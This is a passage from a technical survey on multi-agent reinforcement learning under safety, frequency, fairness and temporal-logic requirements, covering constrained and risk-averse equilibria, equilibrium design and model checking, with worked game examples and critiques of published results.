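where $V^c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price. This amounts to subtracting $\lambda c$ from every agent's reward, so any algorithm for ordinary potential games can handle it. The designer raises the price while the agents exceed the limit and lowers it while they have room to spare. If no policy meets the limit, the price keeps rising.

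The method is sound for a single agent because the best value under the limit equals the value at the best penalty, a property called strong duality. Alatur and colleagues show that strong duality can fail when several agents choose independently. In their example, two agents share these rewards, and both may choose action 2 at most half the time.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
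| Agent 1: action 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, their expected reward is $3 - q_1 - q_2 + 3q_1q_2$, and the limit is $q_1q_2 \le 1/2$. The best permitted choice is $q_1 = q_2 = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, which gives an expected reward of 3.09.

No price leads the agents to the best permitted policy. At a price below 1, they do best by always choosing action 2 together, which breaks the limit. Above 1, they always choose action 1 and earn 3. At a price of exactly 1, both options are worth 3 after the charge, while the best permitted policy is worth only 2.59. The method may therefore return a policy that breaks the limit every time. It also predicts the wrong value, 3.5 instead of 3.09.

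A shared coin flip that sends both agents to action 1 half the time and to action 2 the other half would earn them $(3 + 4)/2 = 3.5$ and exactly meet the limit. So the failure comes from requiring independent choices, which makes the set of possible outcomes non-convex. Even with a shared coin, the designer has to average the policies that arise at the critical penalty, because one is too cautious and the other too risky.

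Hakami and Dehghan (2014), in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use Lagrange multipliers differently. Each agent has its own cost limit and treats the others as part of its environment, so it faces a single-agent problem. The agents adjust their behaviour fastest, their action values more slowly and their multipliers slowest. Hakami and Dehghan prove that the method converges and test it on resource control in wireless networks.

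### Taking turns within the limit

Alatur and colleagues avoid a common price by letting one agent change its policy at a time:

1. Start with a joint policy that meets the limits.
2. Each agent works out its best permitted response while the others keep their policies fixed. This is a single-agent problem, so the Lagrangian method works here.
3. The agent that would gain most switches to its new policy.
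4. Repeat until no agent can find a gain of more than $\epsilon/2$.

Since each agent's calculation may be off by $\epsilon/2$, no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ when the method stops. With $n$ agents, $H$ rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$. Each switch raises it by more than $\epsilon/2$, so the method stops after at most $2nH/\epsilon$ switches. For two agents, six rounds and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 240 switches.

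With only one limit, a starting policy that meets it is easy to find. The designer treats the agents as one and minimises the cost. This problem always has a deterministic solution, which the agents can carry out separately. Finding a starting policy can be hard when there are several limits. Every later policy must also meet the limits, because otherwise the search can get stuck at a policy that breaks them.

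If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, the number of samples they need to learn depends on $\zeta$, the slack that the strong Slater condition guarantees. When they can sample the result of any action in any state, the number they need grows roughly as $H^8/(\epsilon^3\zeta^2)$, so halving $\zeta$ quadruples it. If they have to explore by playing the game and stay within the limit while they learn, the bound grows as $H^{10}/(\epsilon^5 c^2)$, where $c$ is at most $\zeta$. For the 5% limit on crashes, $\zeta$ is 0.05. For the 60% floor, $\zeta$ isn't positive, so these learning guarantees don't apply.

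Alatur and colleagues tested the version with known transitions on two agents that cross a four-by-four grid to a shared target in six steps. A collision costs 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.1. Over 20 runs, the agents started with no collisions and ended close to the limit, with a policy that collides once with probability 0.1. A designer should therefore not expect a limit to produce fewer violations than it allows. By contrast, one of the pricing method's solutions collides every time.

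The method finds a constrained Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good or fair one. At the crossing with a 60% floor, suppose both drivers start by always waiting. The first to switch goes 40% of the time, which uses up the allowance, so the other can never go. The first driver's payoff is 6.4 and the other's is 4.4, and only the order of moves determines who gets which.

Jordan and Kamgarpour let all players learn at once in one-shot potential games. Each player follows the gradient of its own utility plus a barrier term that falls steeply near a limit, which keeps the players within it. Starting from a permitted policy, the method comes within $\epsilon$ of a constrained Nash equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$. At the crossing, two drivers that started with the same probabilities would stay equal, and each would end up waiting about 77% of the time. Both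 would get 5.17, but they would crash in 5% of encounters. When one driver takes the whole allowance, they never crash. The 60% floor permits both outcomes, so a designer who also cares about fairness or crashes has to add separate requirements for them.

### Limits on a whole fleet

When there are many similar agents, a designer can limit how they are distributed. Mean-field methods track the share of agents in each state instead of each agent. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) applies this approach to ride-hailing companies, which move empty cars to where they expect customers. In response to public concern about equity, it requires a minimum level of access to the service, which restricts how the fleet may be distributed at every step. The paper first develops a planner for known dynamics and then a learning method. Jusup, Pásztor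 and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, also study vehicle repositioning under a safety condition on the whole fleet, and use an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the dynamics.

A limit at every step is stricter than one on total visits, since a company can't make up for an empty district today by sending extra cars tomorrow. It is also harder to meet with a small fleet, because the share of cars in each district varies more by chance. Suppose each car independently goes to an outlying district with probability 30%. The actual share typically differs from 30% by about 14 percentage points with 10 cars, but by about 1.4 points with 1,000. A company with 1,000 cars that wants at least 30% there almost all the time could therefore aim for 33%.

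A company that controls every car can also enforce a limit on visits. The self-employed taxi drivers that Mguni and colleagues consider can ignore the limit, so a company would have to pay them to follow it.

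## Making agents cautious

A conservative objective gives extra weight to outcomes that are bad for the agent itself, so the designer doesn't have to name the states that matter, as they would with a penalty, a limit or a density error.

### From the average to the worst case

Suppose a driver at the crossing expects the other to go 10% of the time. The reward for waiting is 6 if the other driver waits and 2 if the other driver goes. The reward for going is 7 if the other driver waits and 0 if both go. The table shows the value of each action under four objectives.

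| Objective | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Expected payoff minus half the variance | 4.88 | 4.10 |
| Entropic risk with $\tau = 0.5$ | 5.01 | 4.12 |
| Worst case | 2 | 0 |

Only the first objective favours going. The second is a variance penalty, which Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) use to define a risk-averse equilibrium in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*. It penalises rewards above the mean as well as those below it. An action that gives a reward of 1 or 11 with equal probability has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so its value under this objective is −6.5. The agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed reward of 1, even though the action never gives less than that. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to penalise only downside variance.

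Entropic risk doesn't have this problem. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, state it as a loss. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the value of an uncertain payoff $u$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau u}\big].$$

As $\tau$ approaches 0, this becomes the expected payoff. As $\tau$ grows without limit, it becomes the worst payoff that has positive probability. For small $\tau$, it is close to the mean minus $\tau/2$ times the variance.

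Both measures depend on the units of reward. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on an entropic agent's choices as doubling $\tau$, so a level of caution that works in one game may be far too high or too low in another.

### Risk from the environment and from other agents

A hunter can miss the stag because the animal escapes or because the other hunter goes after a hare. Gonzales and colleagues treat these two risks separately because the environment's probabilities stay fixed while the other agents' policies change as they learn.

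In *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025), agents are also cautious about both the environment and each other. They evaluate each action using pessimistic versions of the transition probabilities and the other player's policy. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) leaves out the pessimism about transition probabilities for simplicity, so its agents are cautious about each other but risk-neutral about dangers that arise purely by chance.

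Agents in this line of work are not averse to their own randomness. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, explain that an equilibrium may otherwise not exist. But this assumption lets an agent reduce its measured risk by randomising.

In the main example from Slumbers and colleagues, two cars are stuck behind tractors. Each gets 5 if both stay in lane and −50 if both overtake. If only one overtakes, it gets 20 and the other gets 0. Suppose one car overtakes 1% of the time. Slumbers and colleagues claim that staying in lane is optimal for the other car if the weight on variance is above 0.32, but they compare only two policies, one that almost always stays and one that almost always overtakes. At a weight of 0.32, the best response is to overtake 46% of the time. Staying in lane as much as the rules allow is optimal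 only at weights above about 2.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Caution alone often doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents play. With $\tau = 0.5$, a hunter in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, −10, 3 and 1 prefers Stag to Hare only if the other hunts stag with probability above 99.9%, compared with 11/12 (about 92%) for a risk-neutral hunter. But if the other is certain to hunt stag, doing the same carries no risk, so Stag/Stag remains an equilibrium at every $\tau$. Both pure equilibria at the crossing remain equilibria for the same reason.

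Mazumdar and colleagues therefore combine caution with bounded rationality, the assumption that agents choose better actions more often but not always. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, no agent can reduce the following loss by changing its own policy:

$$\max_{p}\Big\{-\sum_{a_i,\,a_{-i}} \pi_i(a_i)\,p(a_{-i})\,r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - \frac{1}{\tau_i} D(p, \pi_{-i})\Big\} + \epsilon_i\,\nu(\pi_i)$$

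The part in braces represents the agent's caution, as if an adversary replaced the others' policy $\pi_{-i}$ with the policy $p$ that is worst for the agent, subject to a penalty $D$ for departing from $\pi_{-i}$. A larger $\tau_i$ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this part is the entropic risk. In the example above, the other driver goes 10% of the time and $\tau = 0.5$. A driver then evaluates going as if the other driver went 79% of the time, with the penalty subtracted from the expected loss.

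The last term rewards randomness. The function $\nu$ can be the negative of the entropy, or a log barrier $-\sum_a \ln \pi_i(a)$, which becomes infinite if any action has zero probability.

### Why there can be only one equilibrium

For two agents, the adversaries turn the problem into a game with four players. Let $z$ contain all four policies, and let $F(z)$ contain the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own policy. The game is strictly monotone if

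$$(z - z') \cdot (F(z) - F(z')) > 0 \quad \text{for all } z \ne z'.$$

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) show that a strictly monotone game has only one equilibrium. If $z$ and $z'$ were two different equilibria, no player could reduce its loss by moving from one towards the other, so $(z - z') \cdot F(z) \le 0$ and $(z' - z) \cdot F(z') \le 0$. The sum of these inequalities contradicts the condition above.

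The payoffs cancel out of this condition, because whatever an agent gains from its payoff table, its adversary loses. Only the terms for caution and randomness remain. For a log barrier with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) prove that the equilibrium is unique if

$$16\,\epsilon_1 \epsilon_2 \tau_1 \tau_2 > 1,$$

whatever the payoffs. For two identical agents, this means that $\epsilon\tau$ must exceed 1/4. The two extremes show why both parameters help. An agent with a very large $\tau$ plans against its own adversary and hardly takes account of what the other agent really does. An agent with a very large $\epsilon$ behaves almost completely at random whatever the other does. In both cases the agents' choices no longer depend much on each other, and this dependence is what creates several equilibria.

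The condition selects an equilibrium without any stated requirement. With $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the hunters have a single equilibrium, in which each chooses Stag only 2.7% of the time. At the crossing, where the original game has infinitely many correlated equilibria, the same settings leave one outcome:

| | Each driver goes | Crashes | Both wait | Payoff to each | Gain from always going |
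|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent randomising, no caution | 33% | 11% | 44% | 4.67 | 0 |
| $\tau = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 14% | 2% | 74% | 5.52 | 0.50 |
| $\tau = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 1.5% | 0.02% | 97% | 5.95 | 0.94 |
| Worst-case planning | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6 | 1 |

The payoffs and gains are those of the original game, without the terms for caution and randomness. As the drivers become more cautious, they crash less and earn more, but they move further from an equilibrium of the original game. The log barrier also keeps the crash probability above zero.

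Hunters with little caution and little randomness still have two equilibria, one near Stag/Stag and another near Hare/Hare, so Gonzales and colleagues go too far in describing the equilibrium as unique by construction.

### Computing it

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that enough caution and randomness also make the equilibrium easy to compute. With two agents, averaging each agent's policy in any coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game gives a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, so no-regret learners can find one. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique. The permitted levels of caution and randomness include settings that reproduce people's average behaviour in 13 games from laboratory experiments, so the requirement is not extreme.

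Backward induction extends this result to Markov games with a fixed number of rounds.

Games without a fixed end are harder. The convergence proof in Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 paper requires a discount factor of at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2L\big(\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}_1|} + \sqrt{|\mathcal{A}_2|}\big)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly monotone the game is and $L$ limits how fast the penalty $D$ can grow. The paper's other assumptions imply that $\alpha$ is at most $\sqrt{2}L$. Even with two actions per player, the theorem therefore covers only discount factors up to 0.2, far below the 0.99 common in practice. The 2026 paper extends the proof to the Kullback–Leibler penalty but still requires the discount factor to be below some threshold. Neither proof contradicts the hardness results for stationary correlated equilibria, because the agents reach an equilibrium of a different game.

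Caution can help in practice even outside the range covered by proofs. Zhang and Mazumdar trained ten cautious and ten risk-neutral pairs of agents in a grid-world game where the two agents could cooperate or defect. The cautious runs converged quickly and to similar rewards, while the risk-neutral runs differed widely and some may never have settled. In a chasing game, the cautious algorithm's average final reward was similar to that of a standard algorithm (36.7 versus 35.5), but its standard deviation over five runs was about half as large.

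### Cautious hunters

Some learning rules select hare even without a risk term, so Gonzales and colleagues compare agents with different levels of caution. In their dynamic stag hunt, two agents move around a nine-by-nine grid, collect resources and then meet to receive a payoff. An agent that chose hare gets 2 regardless of the other's choice, while an agent that chose stag gets 4 if the other also chose stag and 0 otherwise.

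With these payoffs, Stag and Hare both average 2 if the other player is equally likely to choose either, so neither is strictly risk-dominant in the one-shot game. An agent with any degree of caution prefers Hare, which pays 2 for certain. At $\tau = 0.5$ in the entropic formula, the value of Stag under the same odds drops to 1.13.

The least cautious agents learned to hunt the stag together and reached team returns near 60. The most cautious settled on hares and got about 20. (The experiments appear to label cautious agents with small values of the risk parameter, although in the paper's formula small values mean little caution.)

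Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner take a fixed action with some probability at each step. The cautious agents kept most of their return at every noise level, while the returns of the stag hunters fell sharply. But these results are relative to each pair's own return without noise, so a pair whose return fell from 60 to 30 would still earn more than a pair that stayed at 20.

The evidence from Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup, is more favourable to caution. Cautious agents did about as well as risk-neutral ones with their usual partner. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return. Risk-neutral agents, the least cautious of the cautious agents, and agents that computed Nash equilibria kept less than 40%. The risk-neutral agents also randomised, so randomness alone doesn't explain the difference.

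Slumbers and colleagues tested their variance penalty on a version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid-world hunt in which the stag chases the nearest player. A plant is worth 2, and catching the stag together is worth 5 to each player. A player that meets the stag alone loses 2. The training method builds a population of policies, training each new one against a mixture of the existing ones. The equilibrium concept determines the mixture. All five baselines learned to chase the stag, and only the risk-averse agents gathered plants.

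| Both players from | Stags caught | Gorings | Plants gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash population | 28.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Risk-averse population | 0.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 |

At these reward values, the risk-averse pair earned less than a quarter as much as the Nash pair and was gored slightly more often. Making the players cautious would therefore not have helped a designer who wanted to keep them from meeting the stag alone.

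The advantage of caution appeared when Slumbers and colleagues paired the two populations with each other for 1,000 episodes. The risk-averse players went on gathering plants and stayed safe, while the Nash players kept hunting a stag they couldn't catch alone and were gored many times.

Caution had a clearer safety benefit in their driving experiment, a longer version of the overtaking example. Over 50 test episodes, risk-averse cars crashed 5.5 times on average, compared with 38.5 for the best baseline. They waited for oncoming traffic to pass before overtaking. They also had a higher average reward than any baseline, so the baselines' extra crashes did not earn them more reward. Some of the improvement may come from better learning rather than caution itself.

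Seeking risk, the opposite of caution, can also help agents cooperate in a stag hunt. Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, give agents a bonus that puts more weight on the best outcomes. Suppose Stag yields 4 or −10 and Hare yields 3 or 1, depending on the partner's choice, and the partner is equally likely to choose either. Stag averages −3 and Hare 2, but under a strong version of this weighting Stag is worth 3.7 and Hare 3.0. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in a repeated stag hunt. The bonus affects only which actions agents try and fades out during training, so unlike permanent caution, it leaves the final objective unchanged.

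### What caution doesn't cover

A cautious agent avoids a state only if its own reward there is low. At the crossing, caution prevents crashes because a crash gives a reward of 0. Caution would make things worse for an ambulance blocked by two waiting cars, because the cautious drivers in the table both wait at least 74% of the time. It does help with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' fair gambles, which payoff rules can't separate. Higher stakes mean larger losses, so gamblers avoid them if their risk measure covers the source of the randomness.

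Caution can also take agents out of the original set of equilibria. At the crossing, the worst-case payoff is 2 for waiting and 0 for going, so two worst-case planners both wait. As with modified rewards, this matters if an agent returns to its original objective. If one driver starts to maximise its expected payoff, it will always go and get 7, while the cautious driver gets 2. In the stag hunt, worst-case planning leads both hunters to choose Hare, which is an equilibrium, but the worse one.

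Caution does not express a fairness requirement either. Two identical drivers with a unique equilibrium must behave alike, because swapping them would otherwise produce a second equilibrium. If one driver is more cautious than the other, they can behave differently even when the equilibrium is unique. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ for both, $\tau = 3$ for driver 1 and $\tau = 0.25$ for driver 2, the equilibrium is unique, but driver 1 goes 13% of the time and driver 2 goes 47%. Their average payoffs are 4.1 and 5.8, so the burden of avoiding crashes falls on the more cautious driver.

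## Requirements on the order of events

Some requirements depend on the order in which the game visits states. Suppose a delivery robot must reach the charger before it goes through a gate. Here are two short runs:

- Hall, charger, hall, gate
- Hall, gate, hall, charger

Both runs visit the hall twice and the charger and the gate once each, but only the first meets the requirement. Discounting barely distinguishes them, since at a discount factor of 0.99 the charger visit has a weight of 0.99 in the first run and 0.97 in the second.

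Two policies can have identical state densities even when only one of them meets a requirement on the order of events. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 1/2, and one step later a robot either enters a room or stays outside. The robot must never enter after the alarm. Under the first policy, it enters only if the alarm has sounded, and under the second, only if it hasn't. Both policies put the robot in the room half the time and at the same step, so every state has the same density under both. But the first policy breaks the rule in half of all runs, while the second never does.

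The occupancy measure separates these two policies because it also counts the action that follows the alarm. The measure no longer helps if the robot first walks down a corridor that looks the same with or without an alarm. A robot whose policy depends only on the current state must then make the same choice at the door in both cases, so it can obey the rule only by never entering.

### Temporal logic and a memory of progress

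Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements on the order of events as formulas about a whole run. Its main operators are $F$ (eventually), $G$ (always), $X$ (in the next step) and $U$ (until). The symbol $\neg$ means "not".

| Requirement | Formula | What to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Never crash | $G\,\neg\text{crash}$ | Whether a crash has happened |
| Charger before gate | $\neg\text{gate}\ U\ \text{charger}$ | Which came first, if either |
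| Never enter after the alarm | $G(\text{alarm} \to G\,\neg\text{room})$ | Whether the alarm has sounded, and any entry since |
| Keep returning to the charger | $G\,F\,\text{charger}$ | No finite record settles it |

For the second requirement, a designer can add a memory with three values to the game's state: "neither yet", "charger first" and "gate first". The memory switches to "gate first" at most once per run, so the expected number of such switches is the probability of going through the gate too early. This part of the requirement is now an ordinary safety error on a larger set of states. (The formula also requires the robot to reach the charger eventually.)

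The last requirement can't be expressed as a visit count. A robot that recharges once every million steps satisfies it, even though its discounted density at the charger is near zero. A robot that spends its first 1,000 steps at the charger and never returns violates it, despite a density of almost 100, the maximum.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this kind of memory to turn goals into rewards. A small automaton tracks each agent's goal, and the agent gets 1 at the end of a run that meets the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected reward is therefore its probability of meeting the goal. The state must include every agent's memory and the time step. With three agents, three memory values each and runs of up to 50 steps, this can multiply the number of states by $27 \times 51 = 1{,}377$.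 Building an automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the goal's formula, although existing tools process simple goals in milliseconds.

### Searching for an equilibrium with high welfare

*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) also replaces each agent's reward with a specification. An agent's score $J_i$ is the probability that it meets its specification, and welfare is the average score.

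In their main example, a black car from the north meets a blue, a green and an orange car from the east. The black car wants to cross before the green and orange ones. The other three want to cross before the black car, and the blue car also wants to stay a car length ahead of the two behind it. No car may crash. The four goals are incompatible, so the method looks for the best plan that the cars have reason to follow:

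1. It breaks each specification into a graph of subgoals. A specification can require an agent to reach a condition, keep another condition true meanwhile, do tasks in sequence, or do one of several tasks.
2. For every group of agents, it lists the orders in which the members could reach their subgoals.
3. It trains the agents as a single team on each step between subgoals, then chains the steps into complete plans. Many plans share steps, which saves training.
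4. It simulates the plans and ranks them by welfare.
5. Starting with the best, it checks whether the threat of punishment can keep every agent to the plan, and it returns the first plan that passes.

A punishment strategy tells the other agents what to do once agent $j$ has departed from the plan. The harshest one holds agent $j$ to

$$\mathrm{dev}_j = \min_{\tau}\ \max_{\pi_j'}\ J_j(\pi_j', \tau),$$

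where $\tau$ stands for the others' policies, which follow the plan until $j$ departs from it. This is a zero-sum game between agent $j$ and a coalition of everyone else. The plan passes if the estimate of $\mathrm{dev}_j$ is at most $J_j + \epsilon - \delta$ for every agent, where $\epsilon$ is the gain that the designer tolerates and $\delta$ allows for estimation error.

At the crossing, three cars succeed if the black car never moves. But the black car can move into the gap behind the blue one, and the others can't stop it, so this plan fails the check. The method then moves on to a plan in which the black and blue cars succeed.

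Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any plan the method returns is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The method may return nothing, and it may miss better equilibria that aren't on its list. For example, if the blue car doesn't have to keep its distance, three cars can succeed in equilibrium. The blue car waits in the middle of the crossing until the two behind it catch up, but the list doesn't include this plan.

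The specifications belong to the agents, so a designer's requirement counts only if it is part of those specifications. The designer could add a spectator whose goal is the requirement, but the ranking would treat that goal as one among several.

### Benchmarks

Jothimurugan and colleagues compare their method with two baselines. Nash value iteration uses backward induction and chooses the highest-welfare Nash equilibrium at each step. In the other, each agent runs its own Q-learning with a record of everyone's progress. The table shows average welfare over those of the ten runs that finished within 24 hours.

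| Task | Specification-guided search | Nash value iteration | Separate Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars, conflicting goals | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Four cars, as described above | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Four cars, blue needn't keep its distance | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Three cars, compatible goals | 0.90 | 0.98 (4 runs) | 0.23 |
| Five cars, conflicting goals | 0.58 | 0.05 (7 runs) | No run finished |
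| Single lane, lead changes after halfway | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Same, and a third agent must also overtake | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

In these tasks, no agent could gain more than about 0.02 by deviating from the results of the first two methods. With separate Q-learning, the gain was between 0.20 and 0.55. Nash value iteration therefore found equilibria, but some were almost worthless. Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that Nash value iteration does about as well as their method when all agents can succeed. The results on the two single-lane tasks contradict this, since all three agents can succeed in both.

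They also write that in the third task their method learns a plan in which only two cars succeed. Such a plan would normally give a welfare of at most 0.5, so the average of 0.55 suggests that some runs did better.

Even for a game with 100 states and ten steps, at the precision of 0.01 used in the experiments, the proof requires more than ten trillion samples for every state and joint action. The experiments used 1,000, so the proof does not guarantee that their results are equilibria. The evidence for that comes from a separate search for profitable deviations, which could have missed some.

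The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state already visited. With five cars, it used 62 million simulated steps. The bound on how many transitions between subgoals must be trained grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Threats that agents must carry out

The plans are deterministic, so an agent that sees everyone's actions notices a deviation at once. Seeing only the outcomes is not enough, because a move can fail by chance. In the crossing experiments, a car that tries to move stays where it is 5% of the time. If the others saw only its position, they would mistake a failed move for a deviation in 40% of runs with ten planned moves.

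Punishment can also hurt the agents that carry it out. The calculation of $\mathrm{dev}_j$ leaves out their scores, so a car may threaten to block the crossing even if this would stop it from reaching its own goal. A Nash equilibrium allows such threats because no agent has to carry them out while everyone follows the policy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter because it requires following the policy to be worthwhile after every possible history, including one with a deviation.

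### Learning with a required probability

Adalat and colleagues look for an equilibrium of either kind in which a chosen agent meets its temporal goal with at least a given probability, such as 0.9, while the other agents may miss their own targets. If the chosen agent is a spectator whose goal is the designer's requirement, this becomes a constrained method for requirements on the order of events.

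The procedure doesn't require the transition probabilities. It trains the agents with standard algorithms, fixes their policies and searches for profitable deviations. If it finds a large one, it trains the agents once more. It then uses fresh runs to estimate how often each agent meets its goal. Confidence intervals can certify that an agent reaches its target, but a limited search can't prove that no profitable deviation exists. If the procedure fails, a suitable equilibrium may still exist.

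*SLICR* (2026) guides multi-agent learning with Strategy Logic, whose formulas can refer to the agents' strategies as well as to events.

### Paying for a temporal goal

In the methods above, the agents have temporal goals. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) study agents that care only about their long-run average reward. A principal, an outside party with a temporal goal, adds bonuses to certain states for certain agents, within a budget. The paper calls this equilibrium design.

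In their example, two robots shuttle forever between opposite corners of a three-by-two grid. Each robot loses 1 per step and gains 3 on each arrival at a corner, so it averages 1/2 per step on a shortest route. Each has two shortest routes, through different middle squares. In some equilibria, both robots use the same middle square and keep meeting there. The principal can add 1 to the reward for each arrival by one of these routes, choosing a different route for each robot. Each robot then averages 1 per step on the route chosen for it and less on any other, so the robots do not keep meeting in any equilibrium.

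The budget limits the sum of the listed bonuses, not the total that the principal pays. The bonuses listed here add up to 4, but the principal pays an average of 1 per step forever.

The weak implementation problem is to decide whether some bonuses within the budget make the goal hold in at least one Nash equilibrium. With a budget of zero, this means deciding whether the original game already has such an equilibrium. Strong implementation requires that an equilibrium exist and that the goal hold in every equilibrium.

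The algorithm for the weak version again relies on punishment. A run can come from an equilibrium exactly when no agent could gain by deviating if the others then punished it as harshly as possible. The algorithm guesses the bonuses and the punishments, removes moves that would give an agent an incentive to deviate, and looks for a remaining run that meets the goal.

The difficulty depends on the language used to state the goal. GR(1) is a fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL) that can express conditions such as "if parcels keep arriving, the robots keep returning to the depot".

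| Problem | LTL goal | GR(1) goal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong implementation | PSPACE-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Smallest budget, weak | FPSPACE-complete | $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete |
| Smallest budget, strong | FPSPACE-complete | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P}$-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. $\Sigma_2^P$ lies between NP and PSPACE. The classes whose names start with F contain problems whose answer is a number rather than yes or no. If the agents had LTL goals of their own, even checking whether some equilibrium meets an LTL requirement would be 2EXPTIME-complete, which is much harder.

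The principal can also require a minimum level of welfare, either utilitarian (the sum of payoffs) or egalitarian (the lowest payoff). Suppose each step lowers the second robot's payoff by 2 instead of 1. Without bonuses, the robots' average payoffs are then 1/2 and −1/2. These sum to zero, but if payoffs represent energy, the second robot still runs out.

Gutierrez and colleagues claim that adding a welfare requirement doesn't change the complexity of weak or strong implementation. Their definition requires the worst equilibrium to reach the minimum welfare, but their procedure for weak implementation only searches for one equilibrium that reaches it. The proof therefore doesn't establish the NP result for weak implementation with a GR(1) goal.

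The framework assumes that the principal knows the whole game and that nothing happens by chance. The bonuses depend only on the current state, so they can't always enforce a safety goal. For example, a single forbidden entry after an alarm doesn't change a long-run average, and the principal can't respond by withholding later bonuses. If the state also recorded progress, the principal could stop the bonuses after a violation.

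### Model checking of equilibria

A model checker is a program that tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. PRISM-games is a model checker for games with known probabilities, and it can also compute equilibria in which each agent has a temporal goal. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games and a fairness rule that minimises the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The same group's survey, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), describes the wider system, which handles both finite and infinite runs.

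In one example, three cars meet at an intersection, and the second car's path crosses those of the other two. A car gets 5 for going safely and −5 for yielding while another goes. If all three yield, each gets −10, and crashes bring a far larger penalty.

| Equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Highest total, Nash or correlated | 5, −5, 5 |
| Fairest Nash | −9.25, −9.93, −9.32 |
| Fairest correlated | 0, 0, 0 |

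In the fairest correlated equilibrium, a coin flip decides whether the second car or the other two go. Without a shared signal, all three cars yield 85% of the time in the fairest equilibrium, so their outcomes are almost equal but all bad.

Correlation also speeds up the computation. In random one-shot games with three players and four actions each, finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total took up to 599 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the best correlated equilibrium. With eight players and two actions each, finding the best correlated equilibrium took 0.3 seconds, but the searches for the best Nash equilibrium and the fairest correlated equilibrium exceeded the 30-minute limit.

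The fairness rule could be computed faster. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the highest and lowest payoffs with "if–then" conditions, which a linear-programming solver can't handle. They could instead minimise $u - l$, with every agent's expected payoff constrained to lie between $l$ and $u$. For a one-shot game, this is a linear program with only two more variables than the one that maximises the total payoff.

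## The experiment that compares selection, reward penalties and limits

In 2023, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared density-based selection with two alternatives, a fixed penalty and a threshold on the density error, on the same three games. They first ran each method three times per task, then 20 times for an appendix. The two sets of results differ greatly.

### Three small games

In Fair Gamble, two gamblers each choose a number from 0 to 2, and how the numbers compare determines which of three gambles they play. The stake is 0 in the first gamble, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. One gambler wins the stake from the other at random.

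In Hunters, three hunters share a village and choose each round whether to hunt or guard. A hunter that sets out from the village gets 1, and the others get 0.1. Guarding gives every hunter 0.5. A hunter that stays out for another round gets 0.5, and the others lose 0.5 each. If at most one hunter guards, the hunters lose 3.

In Collect and Explore, three agents are stuck in a forest and share all rewards. Exploring adds 1 to the shared reward, and collecting food near their shelter adds 0.3. Only one agent can go out at a time, so if several choose to, one is selected at random.

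Each game has one requirement of each type:

| | Safety | Frequency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble | Never play for a stake of 1 | Play for a stake of 1 in 10% of rounds | Play the other two gambles equally often |
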